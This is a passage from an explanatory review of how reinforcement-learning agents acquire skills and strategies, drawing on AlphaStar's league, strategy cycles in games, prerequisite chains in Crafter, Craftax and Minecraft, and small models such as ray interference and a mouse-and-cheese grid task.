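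In the same shortened setting, adding main exploiters further raised the main agents' rating, from 1,540 to 1,693, and using both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. Some of this gain may come from the extra computing, since each exploiter is another agent in training.

### Which strategies rose and fell

The clearest account of AlphaStar's changing strategies concerns an earlier version that played only Protoss and trained for 14 days. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the league at first favoured quick, risky attacks with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings that a player can build near the enemy's base) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). The agents later dropped these rushes. Some built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, and others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers. The mix of units also changed throughout training.

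A rush wins quickly against an opponent who isn't ready and leaves the attacker behind if it fails. It therefore makes sense that agents rushed less as defences improved, although DeepMind did not test this explanation, for example by matching late rushing agents against early defenders. Rushes may also have come first because the agents had already seen them in human games.

In the final version, the main Protoss agents changed their units gradually, while the exploiters switched quickly between very different armies. The Nash equilibrium of the league gave most of its weight to recent players. One player created on day 20, for instance, was part of the equilibrium for five days, until newer players completely dominated it. The main agents also got better against 17 test strategies that were not in the league, which is evidence that they were not just learning to beat the league's own players.

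Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 had only main agents. Groups that include exploiters are more numerous, but that explains only part of the difference. The 900 players form about 121 million groups of three, so roughly 2.5% of all groups were cycles. Even if only 90 players were main agents, fewer than 0.2% of the groups made up of main agents were cycles. The main agents therefore mostly replaced weaker strategies with stronger ones, while the exploiters' strategies often beat each other in circles.

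### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people play for fun have many cycles among strategies of middling strength and few among the best or worst. A plot of such a game, with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width, looks like a spinning top. Middling players can have different strengths and weaknesses, so their strategies may beat each other in a cycle. Players close to perfect have few weaknesses to exploit, and there are few ways to play so badly that you lose to everyone.

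"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain extremely long cycles. Two Go programs could use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, look up which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. There are enough codes to arrange a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how often a learning agent would meet a cycle.

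To measure cycles in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering. It works as follows:

1. Find the Nash equilibrium of a table of results.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none remain.

Earlier clusters are stronger, and a larger cluster means more cycling at that level. If a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly.

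Suppose we add two strategies to rock, paper and scissors: "best", which beats everything else, and "worst", which loses to everything else. The first cluster contains only "best", the second contains rock, paper and scissors, and the third contains only "worst". The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top. However, the method can miss weaker cyclic effects. In the earlier table of checkpoints, C beats both others and B beats A, so each checkpoint gets its own cluster despite the 15-point cycle.

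The researchers found the spinning-top shape in nine cases: Hex and Go on 3-by-3 boards, Go on a 4-by-4 board, two sizes of the board game Quoridor, noughts and crosses, a version of noughts and crosses in which making a line loses, Connect Four, and AlphaStar's StarCraft league. For every game except StarCraft, they made about 1,000 agents by varying the depth or amount of search, and included some that tried to lose. In Blotto, by contrast, the clusters kept growing towards the top.

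The StarCraft result is weaker evidence about the game itself. As Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, all of AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat the early ones, which makes the early ones look as if they were trying to lose. The narrow bottom of the spinning top therefore comes from how the league grew. The board games were played on boards so small that the results may not carry over to full-size Go or Hex.

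### How many opponents are enough

The width of the top could determine how many old strategies an agent needs as opponents. In the five-strategy game, suppose the agent starts with rock and always switches to the weakest strategy that beats its current opponent. It will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, without finding "best". If it has to beat all three, "best" is the only strategy that works. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that any strategy that beats every member of a Nash cluster must belong to a stronger cluster.

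They tested the idea on the tables from their nine games. A population began with the weakest strategies, and at each step the weakest strategy that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations went in circles. Above a critical size, which varied between games, the population reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. A population of one strategy was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population size worked in a purely cyclic one.

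Choosing the weakest successful strategy makes the task harder than it is in ordinary training, which may produce a much better strategy. The critical sizes are therefore a poor guide to how many opponents a real agent needs, but they show why a single opponent is sometimes not enough.

### Cycles in human chess and Xiangqi

Human games offer a test that doesn't depend on artificial agents. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected over a billion online games and built a table of results between players of different ratings. Nash clusters were largest and three-way cycles most numerous in the middle of the scale, at about 1300 to 1700, where most players are rated.

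Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles tend to stop players from improving, and suggest that players learn a wider range of openings. But most players would be near the middle of a rating scale even if chess had no cycles, so finding many players where cycles are common is only weak evidence that cycles stop them from improving. Following individual players over time would be a better test.

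Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Their method may exaggerate the peak. When the data had no games between two rating ranges, they filled the gap with the result that Elo ratings predict, and such predictions can't form a cycle. If the gaps were mostly at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are usually fewer players, filling them this way would remove cycles there.

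Chance may also create cycles in the middle. Players with similar ratings win about half their games against each other, so a few lucky results can produce a cycle among three neighbouring rating ranges. Ranges in the middle have close neighbours on both sides, while those at the ends have them on only one. Czarnecki and colleagues found that adding random noise to a purely transitive table also produced larger clusters. Chance is a bigger concern for Xiangqi than for chess because the chess sample was much larger.

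Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style Xiangqi program, which they call black, red and blue. Black beat red with a probability of 0.62, and red beat blue with a probability of 0.54. The third result is misprinted, but presumably blue beat black with a probability of 0.63. Each pair played at least 100 games. With only 100 games, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so red may not be better than blue.

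Together, the results for all three pairs are stronger evidence. The cyclic part is the average of the three leads, (12 + 4 + 13)/3, or about 10 points, with a standard error of about 3. But if the researchers picked this trio from many checkpoints because it formed a cycle, the usual standard error understates the role of chance.

Li and colleagues' program, JiangJun, chooses opponents from the Nash equilibrium of a population. They trained new agents specifically to beat either JiangJun or the AlphaZero-style program. These agents won 25.53% of games against the AlphaZero-style program but only 8.41% against JiangJun. Plain self-play had therefore left the AlphaZero-style program with more weaknesses to exploit, even in a game where both players can see the whole board.

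### Why AlphaGo Zero could still improve smoothly

AlphaGo Zero seems to be a counterexample. It learned Go by self-play without a league, and its designers reported that it improved smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

A smooth rating curve doesn't rule out cycles, because a rating captures only the transitive part of the results. AlphaStar's plain self-play agents had high ratings but lost to some of their past selves. AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network had to beat the current best one wouldn't prevent cycles either, because agents that switched from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would each beat the one before.

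Go may also have fewer cycles that matter in practice. Both players see the whole board, so a perfect player doesn't need to be unpredictable, whereas a StarCraft player who always builds the same army is easy to counter. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that tree search also helps, because it starts an agent higher up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. They argue that AlphaStar needed a more elaborate league partly because it had no search, even though imitating people also started it high up.

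These explanations are compatible, and the Xiangqi program suggests that search alone doesn't remove all cycles. Playing all of AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints against each other and separating the cyclic part of the results from the rest would measure how much cycling its smooth curve doesn't show.

### Telling progress from rotation

Noise in the learning process can also make a strategy rise and fall in popularity, and is a third possible cause. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) treat each agent's update as a fixed rule plus a random disturbance, and describe "quasi-cycles" in which the randomness keeps agents oscillating. Their examples are very small games, such as matching pennies, so it is unknown how much this matters in a game like StarCraft. Repeating a run from the same checkpoint with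 different random choices would help distinguish these oscillations from cycles caused by real counter-strategies.

A sequence of strategies is progress if the newest agent generally beats its earlier versions, including much older ones, and also does better against opponents it didn't train against. It is rotation if learning to beat the latest version makes the agent vulnerable again to an older one. Both can happen at once, as they did in AlphaStar's plain self-play, so it is useful to measure how much of each occurs.

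When strategies beat each other in a pure cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the order in which an agent learns them means little. Every run moves through the cycle in the same direction, but the starting point alone decides which move appears first. A run that starts with rock finds paper before scissors, while a run that starts with paper finds scissors before rock.

By these standards, the change from rushes to stronger economies in AlphaStar looks mostly like progress, though the best measurements come from the later version and the description of the rushes from the earlier one. The league may also have helped make the change permanent by matching agents against old strategies that could still beat them, so they still needed to be able to stop a rush. With plain self-play, they might have stopped practising that defence once rushes disappeared, and rushes could then have become worthwhile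 again.

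## Crafting games: how prerequisites fix the order of skills

In a crafting game, an agent gathers materials and makes tools, and the rules require some items before others. Part of the order in which agents learn skills is therefore the same in every successful run. The rest depends on the learning method, the rewards and chance. The agents in these studies play alone, so no opponent's progress can change the order. They play Crafter, a small two-dimensional game, its larger successor Craftax, or the commercial game Minecraft. Several of the experiments used ten random seeds, far more than the studies of chess or Go.

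### The route to a diamond

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new random world of grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent has 17 actions and must eat, drink, sleep and fight off monsters to survive. It earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. Its reward also rises or falls by 0.1 for each health point it regains or loses.

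The hardest tool-making route ends with a diamond. The agent first collects wood from trees by hand and uses it to place a table. Next to the table, it can make a wooden pickaxe, which lets it mine stone and coal. It can then use wood and stone to make a stone pickaxe, which lets it mine iron. It also has to build a furnace from stone. When it stands near both the table and the furnace, it can use wood, coal and iron to make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine a diamond.

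This route includes ten achievements. An achievement's depth is the length of the longest chain of required achievements that ends with it. Collecting wood has a depth of 1, making a wooden pickaxe 3, and collecting a diamond 8.

### Why mastering one step reveals the next

Suppose a chain has three skills, and an agent that is ready to try a skill succeeds by chance one time in ten. The agent then completes the chain once in 1,000 tries (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Once it has learned to perform the first skill 90% of the time, it completes the chain 9 times in 1,000 tries (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1). Once it has learned the second skill equally well, it completes the chain 81 times in 1,000 tries (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

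The third skill is no easier than before, but the agent can attempt it in 810 of 1,000 tries instead of 10. This only works if the earlier steps earn their own rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, nothing reinforces the first skill until the agent has completed all three by chance.

In Crafter, an agent that acted at random collected wood in 24.4% of episodes, placed a table in 4.4% and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3%. If it collected wood as often as the best of Hafner's trained agents (92.7%) but otherwise acted at random, it would make a pickaxe in about 1.1% of episodes, nearly four times as often.

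An agent may need to learn easier tasks first even when a game's rules don't require it. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a navigation task in Minecraft with five levels, from a single room with a target to four rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on the last level made no progress. An agent that went through the levels in sequence learned the last one acceptably well.

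### Forced and free orders

The order of two skills is forced if the rules make the second impossible without the first, so that every successful agent must show them in that order. Otherwise the order is free. Hide-and-seek is a looser case, because seekers could use ramps from the start but gain little from them until hiders build forts.

A forced order is easy to recognise in Crafter's learning curves. An agent must collect wood before it can place a table in the same episode, so its success rate for tables can never be higher than its success rate for wood. Whatever success rate is chosen as the threshold for having learned a skill, tables never reach it before wood does. The choice of threshold can change the order of two skills only when neither skill is a prerequisite for the other.

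Crafter also has a short chain for growing food, in which the agent collects a sapling, plants it and later eats the ripe plant. This chain is independent of the one that leads from wood to a table to a wooden pickaxe. Without prerequisites, these six skills could come in 6! = 720 orders. The prerequisites fix the order within each chain, so only 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 orders are possible.

The route to the diamond leaves much less freedom. Its first three and last two achievements have fixed places. In between, stone, the stone pickaxe and iron must come in that order, the furnace can go in any of three places after stone, and coal can then go in any of five. That makes 15 possible orders, compared with more than 3.6 million if the ten achievements could come in any order. Two agents that both collect diamonds will therefore have learned these skills in much the same order, even if they learned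 by very different methods.

### What Crafter agents learned

Hafner trained three algorithms for a million steps each, with ten seeds per algorithm. Rainbow learns how valuable each action is. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the method the hide-and-seek agents used. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The table gives the percentage of training episodes in which agents unlocked each achievement. The human figures come from 100 episodes played by five experts who had read the instructions and practised for several hours.

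| Achievement | Depth | Random | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 1 | 24.4 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place table | 2 | 4.4 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Collect coal | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Place furnace | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 32 |
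| Make stone pickaxe | 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Collect iron | 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Collect diamond | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Collect sapling | 1 | 50.2 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Place plant | 2 | 44.6 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 84.4 | 24 |
| Eat plant | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8 |

These rates are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how early the agents learned a skill and how reliable they became at it. They therefore show the order of acquisition only indirectly.

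Every column follows the order that prerequisites force, but the rest of the order varies. Ranking the six steps of the two short chains by success rate gives three of the 20 possible interleavings. Rainbow and the random agent were both more successful at each of the first two plant steps than at collecting wood, which suggests that Rainbow mostly got better at what it was already likely to do by chance. For PPO and DreamerV2, collecting wood ranks first, and the remaining steps alternate between the two chains. PPO's exact ranking is uncertain because three of its rates are within two points of each other. The human experts unlocked all three wood steps in every episode and often ignored plants.

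The furnace and the stone pickaxe have the same depth. DreamerV2 placed a furnace nine times as often as it made a stone pickaxe, while the humans made the pickaxe more than twice as often as they placed a furnace. People who have read the rules know that they need the pickaxe to reach iron and that the furnace is useful only after that. The agent earns 1 point for either, and the pickaxe takes wood as well as stone.

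### Shallow skills that come late

Depth measures how many skills must come first, but not how long or difficult each one is. Eating a plant and making a wooden pickaxe are both three levels deep, yet DreamerV2 made the pickaxe in 59.6% of episodes and ate a plant in 0.1%. It also mined coal and placed a furnace more often than it ate a plant, although both tasks are deeper. Even the human experts collected diamonds more often than they ate plants. A sapling takes many hundreds of time steps to ripen, and the player has to protect it from monsters until then.

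Far more training didn't remove this exception. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster and trained a version of PPO with memory for a billion steps, a thousand times as long as Hafner's agents. Across ten seeds, the agents learned to unlock 20 of the 22 achievements reliably. They collected diamonds (depth 8) fairly reliably but ate plants (depth 3) only very rarely.

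The full version of Craftax adds eight floors below the surface and has 65 achievements. Agents used some easy skills less often as training went on. Zombies live only on the surface, and the agents defeated fewer of them as they learned to go underground for larger rewards. The agents with memory went underground most, and their zombie defeats fell the most. They may still have been able to defeat zombies but met fewer of them. They also ignored plants entirely.

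These agents hardly ever got past the first dungeon floor, and training four seeds for 10 billion steps barely helped. In both the 1-billion-step and 10-billion-step runs, the reward rose faster near the end, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to the falling learning rate. When an agent learns a skill can therefore depend on how long the researchers planned to train it. Craftax was still far from solved in November 2025, when *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward.

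### Diamonds in Minecraft

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025). The agent earned 1 point per episode for each of 12 milestones: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The usual recipes allow only six orders. The stick and the crafting table can swap places, and the furnace can come before, between or after the stone pickaxe and the iron ore.

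All ten runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by then the agents were getting diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. Every run therefore acquired the skill if one diamond is enough, but the average agent did not if the threshold is 1% of episodes. PPO and two other algorithms never found a diamond, though the stronger of these got as far as the iron pickaxe. The algorithms therefore differed mainly in how far they got through a nearly fixed sequence of skills.

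Agents can sometimes get an item without its usual prerequisites. An agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) got small amounts of stone and iron from explosions and treasure chests instead of by mining. Players normally make sticks from planks but can also get them by breaking leaves. A list of prerequisites should therefore include every way to get an item, or an unusual run may seem to break the rules.

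In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), agents use Minecraft's ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, so collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A random agent with an even chance of attacking at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone therefore never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes found a shortcut and got sticks from leaves.

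Baker and colleagues first trained a model to imitate players in 70,000 hours of online video. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from this model learned everything up to mining iron ore and building furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron. When the model first had extra imitation training on videos of the early game, the agent learned the whole sequence. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

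This agent had a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned from the videos. An agent trained without the penalty stopped improving after 100,000 episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think that while it was learning to collect logs and make planks, it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe before it could benefit from making one. The forced order applies to what an agent achieves in the game, but a network that has learned from people may already have some knowledge of a later skill before it can carry out the earlier ones, and may lose that knowledge in the meantime.

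### Changing the rewards

Matthews and colleagues first gave 1 point for every achievement in Craftax. Agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly, so they learned to avoid them. The researchers then made harder achievements worth 3, 5 or 8 points, and agents began to explore the first dungeon floor. Changing the rewards can change which skill is worth learning first even when the rules stay the same, as with attack and defence in capture the flag.

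Rewards for exploration can also favour different skills. In the same study, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations within an episode lowered the agents' overall reward, but these agents ate plants more often than any others. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) tested a temporary bonus in Crafter and found that average success rates rose for 13 achievements and fell for six.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest changes. Agents were asked to obtain one of 107 Minecraft items, and an item counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 5% of the time.

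| Training | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Reward for the requested item only | 17 |
| Small bonus for every new item in an episode | 43 |
| Bonus only for items the agent can't yet obtain reliably | About 70 |
| The same, with more practice on items whose success rate is changing | 82 |

The first agent learned only items that are available on the surface. The second also learned to make stone tools and a few iron items, and the third learned most of the iron items. The fourth also made half of the golden items and a few diamond ones. The rewards and the choice of practice tasks therefore affected how far the agents got, but the agents seem to have reached the main levels in the same order. The table shows only one run per method, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but Kanitscheider and colleagues report little variation between runs.

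In another version, the agent practised mainly the items it was getting better at and ignored those it was getting worse at. It learned 79 items but repeatedly forgot many of them. As it improved at surface items, it spent more time on the surface and forgot how to get items from underground. It recovered these skills after about 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, so a single acquisition date would describe them poorly.

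Some agents complete the first few steps with no reward from the game. In an episode shown in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), one such agent collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword. The rules force this order within any episode, so the episode doesn't show which skill the agent learned first. Other methods build the prerequisites into training. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) describes a Craftax curriculum that uses a dependency graph based on the game's code, so the designers partly chose the order in which its agents learn.

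### Changing the prerequisites

Researchers can test whether the rules cause the order by changing the rules. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces versions of Crafter with different terrain, survival rules and prerequisites. In one version, the player can mine diamonds by hand but needs two of them to place a table, so collecting a diamond moves from depth 8 to depth 1.

An agent based on the language model GPT-4 collected diamonds more often in this version than in ordinary Crafter and placed tables less often, as one would expect if prerequisites determine which achievements are easy. But the agent had only five episodes to learn from and began with general knowledge about how such games usually work. Tang and colleagues also measured its success rates rather than the order in which it learned the skills.

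DreamerV3 also trained separately in each version for a million steps. Its overall score, which averages success rates with extra weight on rare achievements, was 14.2% in ordinary Crafter and 12.1% in a version with changed prerequisites. When the terrain and survival rules changed as well, it fell to 4.0%. The new rules therefore affected learning, but these scores can't establish the order in which the agent learned skills, because two agents can get the same score after learning them in different orders.

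The layout of the world can affect how often agents reach a goal, even when the prerequisites stay the same. In one of the Craftax experiments, a training method randomly swapped pairs of map squares, with one square in each pair near the agent's starting point. Agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of episodes on these maps, compared with 7% on normal ones, probably because useful materials were closer.

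A better test of the prerequisites would be to train reinforcement learning agents from several seeds in both ordinary Crafter and the version with easy diamonds, and record every achievement throughout training. If the prerequisites determine the order, diamonds should move from the end to near the beginning in every run, ahead of tables. Achievements whose rules stayed the same, such as drinking water, should move much less.

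## Small models that show why learning comes in steps

In the crafting games, skills come one after another partly because some are prerequisites for others. Skills can also come in steps without prerequisites, as a task with only two choices shows. An agent that learns from its own attempts improves very slowly at anything it rarely gets right, then fast once it succeeds more often. Two more possible causes appear in slightly larger models, where skills can compete for the same parameters and training can favor simple strategies over complex ones.

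### A task with two choices

Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons. One earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The agent has a single parameter, θ, and presses the rewarded button with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, p is 50%, and when θ is −4.6, p is 1%. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p changes little when it is close to 0 or 1.

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The expected reward here is p, so θ rises at the rate p(1 − p), and p rises at p(1 − p) times that rate:

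dp/dt = (p(1 − p))²

In supervised learning, a teacher gives the right answer every time, and training raises the logarithm of p. In that case θ rises at the rate 1 − p, which gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

The agent with no teacher learns only from attempts that earn a reward, which are a fraction p of the total, so the two rates differ by a factor of p. At p = 0.01 it learns 100 times more slowly, and the difference disappears as p approaches 1.

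Adding up the time spent at each value of p gives the wait until a policy gradient agent that starts at p₀ succeeds half the time:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

When p₀ is small, the first term dominates, so the wait grows roughly in proportion to 1/p₀. The units of time in the table depend on the learning rate.

| Starting chance | Time to reach 50%, policy gradient | Time to reach 50%, supervised |
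|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |

An agent that starts at 1% takes 95 units to reach 10%, then only 27 more to reach 90%. The learning curve looks like a long plateau followed by a breakthrough, although the learning rule is the same throughout.

Suppose an agent learns two unrelated skills, one starting at 1% and the other at 0.1%. When the first reaches 90%, the second has risen only to 0.11%. Someone who saw just the two learning curves might conclude that the first skill was a prerequisite for the second.

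These equations describe the average update. A real agent with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt may go hundreds of attempts without a reward, or succeed early by luck, so the time at which it learns will vary. Many training programs also enlarge updates when recent ones have been small, which could shorten the plateau.

### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied what happens when skills like these share a parameter. In their smallest example, an agent should press the left button after signal A and the right button after signal B. Its chances of pressing the correct button, p₁ for A and p₂ for B, depend on three parameters. One affects only the response to A, and another affects only the response to B. The third is a general preference for the left button, which helps with A and hurts with B.

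Writing a for p₁(1 − p₁) and b for p₂(1 − p₂), the two chances change at the rates

dp₁/dt = 2a² − ab

dp₂/dt = 2b² − ab

The first term in each is what the agent gains from its successes with that signal, and the second is what it loses by learning the other one. The agent gets worse at signal A whenever b is more than twice a. When both chances are small, this happens whenever it succeeds more than twice as often with B as with A.

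Suppose p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 20%. Then a is 0.0475 and b is 0.16, so p₂ rises at a rate of 0.044 while p₁ falls at a rate of 0.003. Under these equations, p₁ keeps falling until it reaches about 0.8%, when the agent has almost mastered signal B. It starts to improve at A only then, and by the 1/p rule this takes about six times as long as it would have from 5%. Schaul and colleagues found that a run through a plateau about this flat takes roughly ten times as long as one in which both skills improve together.

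This problem, called ray interference, occurs only when learning one skill harms the other and the agent learns more slowly at whatever it does badly. Giving each signal its own parameters removes the first condition. Supervised training or collecting the data with random button presses removes the second. In the two-signal task, removing either condition eliminated the problem.

Unequal starts are common enough for this to matter. If both chances begin near zero, with starting points spread evenly by angle on a plot of p₁ against p₂, 59% of runs begin in a region where one skill suppresses the other. In simulations where the two chances initially added up to 0.2, 20% of runs passed through a plateau where progress was at least ten times slower than on the plateau in the example above.

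With eight signals and eight buttons, the agent typically learned about three associations before its first plateau, then learned the rest mostly one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons why the plateaus lengthen. First, the last skills have been suppressed longest, so the agent has the lowest chance of pressing the right button when it resumes learning them. Second, these skills have to fit around everything the network has already learned. An update that helps a new skill may damage several old ones, and correcting that damage moves the parameters back.

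A full game could strengthen the effect. The two-signal agent sees both signals equally often, but an agent in a game tends to return to places where it already earns rewards, so it gets more data for the skill that is already ahead. Choosing practice tasks by recent progress would make this worse. Something similar may have happened to the Minecraft agent that practised mainly the items it was improving at and repeatedly forgot others. In population-based training, the agent that learns fastest at first can take over the population, even if it is good at only one thing.

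The two conditions suggest several remedies. Designers can train a separate network for each skill and merge them later, or give skills separate parts of one network. They can also mix in random actions or data from other agents. In the two-choice task, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time tries the right button at least 5% of the time, however low p falls. Another option is the natural gradient, which corrects for how little p responds to θ when p is near 0 or 1. In the same task it gives dp/dt = p(1 − p), so an agent that starts at 1% reaches 50% after 4.6 units instead of 108. Schaul and colleagues think it plausible that the natural gradient would help in larger networks too.

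*Ray Interference* does not demonstrate the effect in a full game. It suggests that eating pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts may interfere with each other in Ms. Pac-Man, but also says that many complex tasks show no plateaus. Averaging over many runs can hide plateaus because each run leaves them at a different time, so researchers need to look at individual curves. A plateau alone would not prove interference, since learning a single skill produces one in the two-choice task. A better test is to train a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data and see whether the plateaus disappear.

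### A mouse that learns to find cheese

Ray interference explains why an agent might learn one thing at a time. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why an agent would learn simpler things first. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese after T moves earns a reward of γ^(T − 1), where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.83 after 10 moves and 0.68 after 20.

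The cheese is in a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. When α is between 0 and 1, only a policy that goes straight to the cheese wherever it is is optimal, but the agent can do fairly well by heading for the corner. The researchers looked for four kinds of behaviour.

| Phase | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are |
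| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignores the cheese |
| 2b | Does the same, but goes through the cheese if it is on the way |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

In Phase 2b, the mouse finds the cheese whenever the cheese is no lower and no further right than the mouse, which is true of 29% of random positions. With α = 0.6, the mouse would therefore succeed in 57.5% of all episodes.

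The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly. Regret is the best possible average reward minus the reward the policy earns. In a typical run with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, regret stayed almost level during phase 1, dropped quickly, levelled off again during phase 2b, and dropped a second time as the mouse began to go straight to the cheese.

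### Measuring how simple a policy is

Elliott and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the parameters have to be set for the network to keep its current performance. If many nearby settings work almost equally well, λ is low.

More exactly, λ describes how fast the set of nearly equivalent parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra regret decreases. Suppose a network has two parameters, but only one affects regret, which grows with the square of the error in that parameter. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter then halves the area of acceptable settings, so λ is ½. If both parameters affect regret this way, the area falls to a quarter and λ is 1. In a large network, many parameters matter only in combination or hardly at all, so λ can be far smaller than the number of parameters suggests.

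The theory concerns an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities after each episode. After n episodes, it favours the region where

n × regret + λ log n

is lowest. (This leaves out smaller terms.) The first part grows much faster than the second, so complexity matters most early on and performance matters most later. For example, if a complex policy has a λ that is 100 higher than a simple one's and a regret that is 0.1 lower, the learner prefers the simple policy until about 9,100 episodes and then switches. The change can be abrupt, because small differences in this sum correspond to large differences in probability.

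Unlike the idealised learner, a network follows a single path through the possible settings, one small step at a time, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two relate. Elliott and colleagues therefore treat the theory as a source of predictions, chiefly that λ should rise whenever regret drops.

The test covered 25 runs with different random seeds, all with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The estimates of λ averaged 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The increases between phases are large compared with this spread. Within phase 3, λ gradually fell although the policy hardly changed, so the network seems to have developed simpler ways to represent the same behaviour.

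### Which runs skip a phase

Not every run goes through every phase. The settings for the 25 runs were chosen because they most often produced two transitions, so these runs can't show how common the full sequence is. A broader experiment covered 12 combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 seeds each. All the combinations led to phase 1 early in training. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents always skipped phase 2b and went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped it.

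Where phase 2b did occur, the settings predicted its date well. The best fit was

training steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

which explains 99% of the variation. For α = 0.6, it gives about 740 steps with γ = 0.97 and 990 with γ = 0.98. A higher γ makes detours cost less, so the agent has less reason to stop wandering. More random cheese also delayed phase 2b, even though it made ignoring the cheese more expensive.

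Whether these phases occur also depends on the environment. If the cheese is always in the corner, the agent never learns to look for it elsewhere. The intermediate phases don't appear when the cheese is always placed at random, because the agent then has no reason to prefer the corner.

In the experiment, better policies had higher λ, but this doesn't show that simplicity determined the order. A policy that reacts to the cheese's position would probably need more precise parameters than one that always moves up or left, whatever caused the agent to learn it later. Moving to the corner is also rewarded unusually consistently from the start, so phase 1 could come from the 1/p effect or from interference. To separate these explanations, researchers could first train the network briefly by imitation, so it starts with a fair chance of going straight to the cheese. If phase 1 then disappears,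 starting chances matter more than simplicity.

### From small models to self-play

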